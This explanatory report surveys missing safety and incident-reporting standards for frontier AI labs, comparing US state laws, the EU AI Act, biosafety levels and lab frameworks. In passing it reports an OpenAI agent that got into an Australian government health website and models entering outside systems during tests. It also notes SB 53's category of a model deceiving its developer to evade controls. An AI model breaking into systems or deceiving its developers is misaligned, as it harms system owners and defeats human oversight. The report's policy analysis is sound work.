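# Missing safety, security and testing standards for frontier AI labs and data centres in 2026

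## What is a standard, and when is one missing?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, though the definition of "frontier" varies across laws and companies. As of December 2026, these labs work under some laws, many voluntary pledges and several draft guidelines. They have few agreed technical standards that specify what to measure, what counts as a pass and who checks.

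A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which the lab computes during training at great expense. Anyone who copies the file and has enough suitable chips can run the model without the lab's permission or its safeguards, so protecting a model largely means protecting that file. The file is kept in an AI data centre, a building or campus where labs train and run their models on specialised chips, with the networks, power supply and cooling those chips need. Labs often rent this space, so the company responsible for the weights may not control physical access to the building.

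### Standards, laws, guidelines, policies and pledges

Standards bodies, including Croatia's national body, HZN, generally define a standard as a document that is based on consensus, has been approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The US government's definition is more detailed. It appears in *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a circular from the White House budget office (OMB) on how federal agencies should use standards, and covers definitions, test methods, performance requirements and management practices, but not codes of ethics or standards of personal conduct.

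A vague document could meet both definitions. A stricter definition is more useful for judging AI. Under it, a technical standard is a published, agreed specification precise enough that two competent checkers would usually reach the same verdict. "Keep the weights secure" does not meet this definition, while "Two named people must approve every copy of the weights" comes much closer.

Unlike a standard, a law binds people whether or not they agreed to it. Under World Trade Organization rules, which OMB cites, a document on product characteristics is a "technical regulation" if compliance is mandatory. Laws can also be much less precise than standards. A legislature may order companies to take reasonable care and leave others to work out what that involves.

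A guideline gives advice that no one is required to follow. A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. The safety frameworks in which labs link dangerous capabilities to safeguards are company policies. A pledge is a public promise. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary and "morally binding" commitment, as Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reported. The companies promised internal monitoring teams, outside assessments and board committees to receive the audit reports. By 8 November the administration had not explained how it would monitor these promises, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press report.

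### The five parts of a working standard

A standard changes what a lab does only if five things are in place:

- **An agreed measure.** Everyone looks at the same property, in the same units or categories.
- **A pass mark or required control.** A score, or a specific safeguard, separates passing from failing.
- **A method of checking.** There is a test, an inspection or a record by which someone can find out.
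- **A qualified independent checker.** The person checking is competent and does not answer to the party under examination.
- **A consequence for failing.** The party that fails loses something, such as a certificate, a grant, a licence or money.

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets a requirement. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) counts laboratory testing, inspection and certification, but also a supplier's own declaration that it complies. A lab that examines itself and announces that it passed has therefore done a form of conformity assessment, even though nobody independent checked the result.

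Usually some parts of a standard exist and others are missing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. A benchmark is a standardised test, so it can supply a measure and much of a method. It does not determine what score makes a model too dangerous to release, who must run the test, or what happens to a company whose model exceeds that score. The Accord does provide for outside assessors, and it names cyber, biological and chemical threats as areas that need safeguards, but the signatories have published no common pass mark for them to apply.

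### Biosafety levels as a worked example

Microbiology has a scheme with all five parts, though not in one document. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have published a laboratory safety manual since 1984. Its best-known feature is a scale of four biosafety levels that match containment to the danger of the organism. Anthropic borrowed the idea for the AI Safety Levels in its safety framework.

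In the fifth edition of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, each higher level gives more protection to laboratory staff, the environment and the community. Level 1 is for well-understood organisms that do not usually make healthy adults ill, and it requires little more than good practice and a sink. Level 2 is for organisms that cause human disease but pose a moderate hazard. It adds restricted access, and protective cabinets for work that might splash or create a spray. Level 3 is for organisms such as the tuberculosis bacterium, which travel through the air and can kill. The laboratory is behind two sets of self-closing doors, air flows inward, and the exhaust air does not recirculate.

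Level 4 is for agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease and have no available vaccine or treatment. Florida State University's *BSL-4* gives Marburg virus as an example. Staff change clothes on the way in, shower on the way out, and work with sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply. Scientists should also handle a close relative of a level 4 agent at level 4 until they have enough data to move it to a lower level.

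The levels supply the first two of the five parts: a measure (which level does this work need?) and the controls each level requires. Choosing the level still takes judgement. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* bases everything on risk assessment, because no single document could list every combination of risk and remedy. Two biosafety officers might well disagree about whether an unusual experiment belongs at level 2 or level 3, but once they settle on level 3, they are unlikely to disagree about whether the lab needs self-closing doors.

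The manual does not supply the other three parts. Its editors say it is advisory and not intended as a regulatory document, though they recognise that some people use it as one. It becomes binding through regulation, and a related set of guidelines shows how funding can also make guidance binding.

The regulation concerns "select agents", a federal list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety*, requires anyone who must register to hold them to write a biosafety plan in proportion to the risk, use procedures sufficient to contain the agent, and test the plan with a drill at least once a year. They "should consider" the CDC/NIH manual when writing the plan. This wording is weak, and it gets most of its force from inspections. Federal inspectors use a CDC checklist and mark each item yes, no or not applicable. One item is whether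 the plan considers the manual's practices and equipment. Others are more concrete, such as that nobody handles the agents on an open bench or that the laboratory tests its air filters every year.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sets out escalating consequences for a laboratory that falls short. The laboratory may enter a corrective action programme and file progress reports, or face closer monitoring and further visits. For violations, the Program can suspend or revoke its registration. It can also refer the case for civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation per violation, according to CDC's *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance*.

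Funders can enforce a standard through the conditions of their grants. NIH has separate guidelines for research on recombinant and synthetic genetic material. An organisation that takes NIH money for such research must apply them to all its projects of that kind, including those NIH does not fund, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. It must keep a standing biosafety committee to review the experiments, and must publicly post the minutes of meetings held since June 2025. If it does not comply, NIH can suspend or end its awards.

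Coverage is uneven as a result. A private company that holds no select agents and takes no NIH money can treat the manual as advice, while an inspector may check a registered laboratory against the same text. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a microbiologist usually knows which organism they will be working with, while a frontier lab can find out what a new model can do only by training and then testing it. This makes the first part, the measure, much harder to supply for AI.

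### Certifying a process and certifying a result

Standards also differ in what they demand. OMB defines a performance standard as one that states the required result but not the method of achieving it, and a prescriptive standard as one that may specify the design, the materials or the way to do the job. Car safety is an example of the first kind. ABC News describes how US government testers run cars with dummies inside into walls, and how regulators use the data to set national standards. A manufacturer can design the front of the car as it likes if the dummy comes through the crash well enough. Many standards mix the two kinds. Potts's slide presentation *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the biosafety manual as performance-based, but the manual's requirement for a self-closing door specifies a design.

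A management-system standard applies to an organisation rather than its products. It sets out the processes the organisation should have, and a certificate shows that it has them. The AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls for them, audit itself, and correct any problems it finds. An outside certifier then examines the records and interviews staff. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

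The certificate does not establish that any particular model is safe. Suppose two labs both test whether their models can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. One withholds a model that gives a slight advantage, and the other releases a model that gives a large one. Both could hold valid certificates if each lab wrote down its criterion, assessed the risk, applied its procedure and kept the records. A lab can fully meet the management-system standard even if nobody has defined a performance standard.

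Process certificates are still useful. To get one, an organisation must name someone responsible and keep records, which any later inspector will need. The certificates also go out of date more slowly than a fixed test score, which helps when models change every few months. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards "where feasible and appropriate", but a performance standard has to state the required result, and that is difficult for many frontier risks. A reader who sees "certified" on a lab's website still needs to find out which kind of standard the lab met.

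The AI Risk Management Framework is looser still. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It gives organisations a shared vocabulary and a long list of things to consider. It is a guideline in the sense used above because it sets no pass marks and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

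### Who writes standards

Most international technical standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies. A subcommittee of their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, developed ISO/IEC 42001. The national bodies vote on each draft, which can be published only if at least 75% of those voting approve it (ISO/IEC Guide 59, 1994). The European counterparts of ISO and IEC are CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission can ask them to write standards that support a particular law. Once the Commission has accepted such a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards of this kind for the EU's AI Act.

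In the United States, NIST develops measurement methods and guidelines but does not regulate. It also runs a consortium in which companies, universities and other organisations contribute to AI measurement. The consortium has grown to about 280 members and now has six task groups, on subjects such as testing and chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments.

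The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit within NIST that evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. It has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025 under a reorganisation announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By 12 October a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, called the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

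CAISSI and CAISI are the same body. ABC News reported in November that CAISSI was "until recently" the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The unit's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the current name but still lists an assessment under the old one. Anything written before the autumn of 2026 will use the older abbreviation. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" only for a system that outdoes people at every kind of thinking.

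The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that says it tests leading AI systems before public release and funds safety research. According to ABC News, its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year.

Industry groups write standards too. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes recommended practices, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body provisionally named Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Under US policy, set out in the OMB circular, a voluntary consensus body must be open to interested parties, give fair notice and hearing, offer an appeals process, and seek general agreement, though not unanimity. It must also be balanced, with no single interest dominating its decisions. This last condition is the hardest to meet for a group that frontier labs set up to write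 rules for their own industry. Even a body that met every condition would not decide how much risk is acceptable, because OMB leaves that decision to regulators.

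## What do laws and official frameworks already require of frontier labs?

Frontier labs already work under binding law in some places. California's law has applied since January 2026, the European Union began enforcing its rules for AI models in August 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Each requires large labs to assess and manage severe risks and to report certain incidents. None specifies how dangerous a model has to be before the lab must withhold it, so the labs supply most of the technical content.

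### California's SB 53

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year counts as a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

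Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models had exceeded the computing threshold. The latest models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek fell below it, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

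The Act addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

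A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The Act lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a general promise to limit access to the weights would cover that topic as fully as a precise rule on who may copy them. The first topic is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so the Act has a place for technical standards once someone writes them.

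The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

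Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The grounds for suing include a lab breaking its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) reuse most of California's definitions, thresholds and framework topics. The table lists the main differences, based on the Illinois General Assembly's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and two law-firm summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026) and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

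| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it happened |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
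| **Annual independent audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together form a "de facto national compliance standard", because labs release the same models across the country. That is a fair description of the paperwork, but the laws don't set a technical standard, since two competent checkers could still disagree about whether a framework's safeguards are good enough.

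New York has gone furthest in creating an authority that might eventually settle such disagreements. Its new office, DIGIT, can issue regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements. Large developers must register with it by 1 January 2027, and the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the labs' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Act lists topics for these reviewers to check but sets no standard for how well the frameworks must address them.

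From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the lab may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report covers whether the lab "substantially complied", any material deviations, and the lab's internal controls. The lab must then publish a redacted version within 30 days.

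The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase familiar from financial auditing. An auditor can report a lab that ignored its own danger threshold, but has little basis for objecting if the lab set that threshold too high. California's SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement in 2025 to address opposition to the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

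### The argument over California's approach

The freedom SB 53 gives labs is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer and published in November, describes the dilemma behind it. Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims.

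A year after the law passed, the study still treats as open which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The level of detail matters most for verification, because nobody can check whether a company has kept a promise that is too vague. The study also finds that California needs a stronger system of evaluators and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It is favourable overall, calling the law a critical first step. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, an adviser now works at OpenAI, and another writer has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

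John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory disclosure is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

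Bailey's argument is strong for test scores, which a new model can make obsolete in months. It's much weaker for rules about who may copy the weights or when a lab must report an incident, because those rules depend far less on what the newest model can do.

California's government wants to go further, and on 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for the state, "not companies themselves", to set baseline standards. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), labs would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are proposals, though Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that they could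 form the basis of a special legislative session.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The risks they must address include harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

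The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

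The Commission's AI Office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not publicly named the recipients. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

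Europe has an official body to check compliance and serious consequences for failure, but it still lacks an agreed way to measure compliance and a threshold for meeting it. Harmonised European standards would normally define words such as "adequate" in technical terms, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models as of that month. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission chose to test its existing Code of Practice first.

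The Code is voluntary and helps providers meet their duties. Under its safety and security chapter, each signatory commits to adopting a safety framework and setting its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes codes of practice and harmonised standards as similar, practical tools. But following the Code, unlike following a published harmonised standard, doesn't create a presumption of conformity. A lab that signs the Code therefore has a recognised way to show compliance, but less legal certainty than a standard would give.

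European standards are late even where the Commission requested them. Its May 2023 request covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, so it applies to a provider's processes, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and doesn't set a safety score for a model.

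EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the standards weren't ready. They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the AI Office must now judge frontier labs' compliance without a harmonised standard.

### The US federal government

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says the federal approach relies largely on voluntary measures, including the Accord, while several bipartisan bills that would require audits and incident reports remain proposals. The government's actions in June 2026 made this approach seem less voluntary.

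That month an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argued that the result is a licensing system in practice. After seeing a rival lose its best models for almost three weeks, a company has good reason to seek approval before a release, even if the process is officially voluntary.

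On the opposing reading, the government's one forceful intervention and some informal pressure in June fall short of a licensing system. Such a system would normally forbid release without a permit, and this order creates no such permit. The government used export controls, a separate and older power, against one company, and the restriction ended within weeks. OpenAI acted on a request.

The second reading is closer to the legal position, though the first better describes the choice a lab faces before a launch. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Under either reading, outsiders therefore can't tell what a model must do to satisfy the government, or whether two labs with similar models would get the same answer.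 A published standard would address this problem whether access is voluntary or compulsory.

The proposals in Washington would fill only part of the gap. One bipartisan draft, analysed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, combines incident reporting and independent verification organisations with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Another proposed framework would require a CAISI evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release under this framework, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI is small enough that it could realistically miss deadlines.

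### Australia, China and the definition of an incident

Two other governments announced standards in November 2026. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reported. China has not yet issued these standards.

Australia gave more detail a week later. Its government plans to require every frontier AI company operating in the country to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety and security framework, and keep up with new rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that there is no draft bill, start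 date or threshold yet. The government has yet to define "frontier AI company", "serious risk" and "incident", or set a deadline for reporting incidents.

On the same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into an incident involving an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself). The agent had got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. It accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents.

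The case is a useful test for any incident-reporting standard, which would first have to define the event. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

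An agent that enters a government website and injures nobody would probably fit none of these categories, and neither would the theft of a frontier model's weights, unless death, injury or a catastrophe followed. The fourth category would not clearly cover the other break-ins of summer 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which its models entered outside systems during tests, and found no attempt at concealment. In September, California's governor responded to such cases by asking state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

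Agents make small mistakes constantly, so a lower bar for reporting would produce more reports than a regulator could read. The standard would need levels of severity and a rule for near misses, which the Australian review wants to make easier to report. Experience with ordinary cybersecurity suggests that agreeing on these rules will be slow. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

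The start of the reporting period needs a definition too. California gives labs 15 days from "discovering" an incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discovering" among the terms the Act leaves undefined. If an automated monitor flags strange activity on Monday, an engineer looks at it on Thursday, and a manager confirms a break-in two weeks later, a lab could argue for any of the three dates. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which is better but still open to argument.

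SB 53 requires the developer to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a customer may be running the agent and may be the first to notice. The Act does not require the developer to notify the owner of a system its model has entered. In the Australian case, that owner was a foreign government.

Incident reports also require little detail. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A more useful report would also include which model was involved, what permissions it had, which safeguards failed, and whether the lab had kept the logs. Unless all labs report these details, officials can't easily compare incidents across labs.

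Finally, the standard would have to specify what the government may do with an incident report. Companies disclose more readily if regulators can't use everything they volunteer against them, so an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended "limited use" protections. But if reports stay secret, other labs can't learn from the accidents. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

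### What courts and regulators use without a standard

An injured person can sue a lab for negligence even where no technical standard exists. The court asks whether the lab took reasonable care, meaning the care a sensible company would have taken in the same circumstances. If there is a recognised standard, whether the lab met it is evidence of whether it took reasonable care, but usually doesn't settle the case. Without one, each side hires experts, and the court judges the lab's conduct against what its rivals do and what the lab knew.

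Following common industry practice is not a complete defence to a negligence claim. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could fall short of reasonable care. A frontier lab that matches its competitors' safeguards could lose on the same reasoning. Negligence law can therefore cover new technology, but it is a poor substitute for a standard because courts decide what care was required only after the harm has happened, and only for the facts of one case.

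Consumer-protection law can hold a company to its own statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. If a lab tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger and it doesn't, the FTC needs no technical standard to show that the statement was false.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its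 models. The investigation shows that a regulator can examine frontier safety using powers that predate the technology, but it is not a finding that either company broke the law.

Because this approach penalises labs for breaking their commitments, a lab can reduce its legal risk by making fewer of them. A careful lab that publishes exact thresholds takes on more legal risk than one that publishes generalities. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to address all ten topics and by penalising materially false statements. But a lab may still weaken its commitments by raising its own danger threshold, if it publishes the revised commitments and a justification within 30 days.

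## Is there an agreed standard for when a frontier model is safe enough?

As of early December 2026, there is no agreed standard for when a frontier model is safe enough to train further, use or release. Each lab decides which dangers to test for, how much danger is too much and which safeguards are sufficient, and publishes these decisions in its own safety framework. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, the evaluation group that proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

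A shared standard would start with a list of hazards, such as help with biological weapons. It would need a severity scale, so that everyone means the same thing by "catastrophic". It would also need a tolerable level of risk, meaning how likely each degree of harm can be before a model's release must be delayed. It would then match safeguards to each level of danger, as the biosafety manual sets requirements for doors and airflow according to the organism.

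The labs are closest to agreement on the hazards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes three common groups: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act harmfully on their own.

They agree much less about severity. SB 53 sets its cut-off at 50 deaths or serious injuries, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An accident that killed 500 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure and uses "existential threats" as an example. Both companies cover their legal duties in separate documents; OpenAI (2026) published its own in May.

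### How aviation and nuclear power put a number on tolerable risk

Regulators in the United States and Europe grade aircraft system failures by their consequences. Under their guidance, a "major" failure, which makes the crew's work significantly harder, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure should happen no more than about once in 10 million hours, and a "catastrophic" one, which would normally destroy the aircraft, no more than about once in a billion.

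The last figure has a simple derivation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it:

(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The figure of 100 was a convenient guess, which the guidance calls arbitrary, but engineers can calculate whether a design meets the resulting target. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which meets the target.

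Nuclear regulators use numbers too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If the roughly 94 American reactors were all exactly that safe, one of them would suffer core damage about once a century. Britain's nuclear regulator says the chance that an accident at a new site kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million.

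Nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for frontier AI, and it would be hard to calculate whether a lab had met one. Aviation had decades of accident data, but no frontier model is known to have caused mass deaths, so there is no past rate from which to estimate the risk. Aircraft parts also fail at measurable rates and mostly independently of each other. But someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can reuse the method and share it with others, so one failure makes the next more likely.

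It is also unclear whether a risk limit should apply to each model, each lab or the whole industry. The choice matters because if twelve labs each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1.2% a year. Someone would also have to decide whether that risk is tolerable, and most of the people exposed to it are not the labs' customers.

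### Three frameworks compared on biological weapons

Without a defined level of tolerable risk, the labs use capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability, and a model that has it needs stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from 17 April. OpenAI is replacing its framework, which dates from April 2025. On 18 August 2026 it announced that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

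The table compares the three on biological weapons, which they all group with chemical weapons. For Google DeepMind, it uses the terms of version 3.0, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First threshold** | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of catastrophic damage | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "CBRN uplift level 1": the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
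| **Second threshold** | The model can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the production cycle without human intervention | None |
| **What crossing triggers** | First: keep or improve existing protections, including filters, access controls and security. Second: extend protections at least as strong to more uses | High: sufficient safeguards before release, and tighter security. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Stronger security for the weights, and a documented argument for safety before general release |
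| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases the board and a separate trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

The three labs' first thresholds sound alike, but each depends on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe" rather than a number. The labs also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's second threshold assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is sensible because if a lab compared each new model with whatever was freely available at the time, every model would look like a small step, even as the total danger grew.

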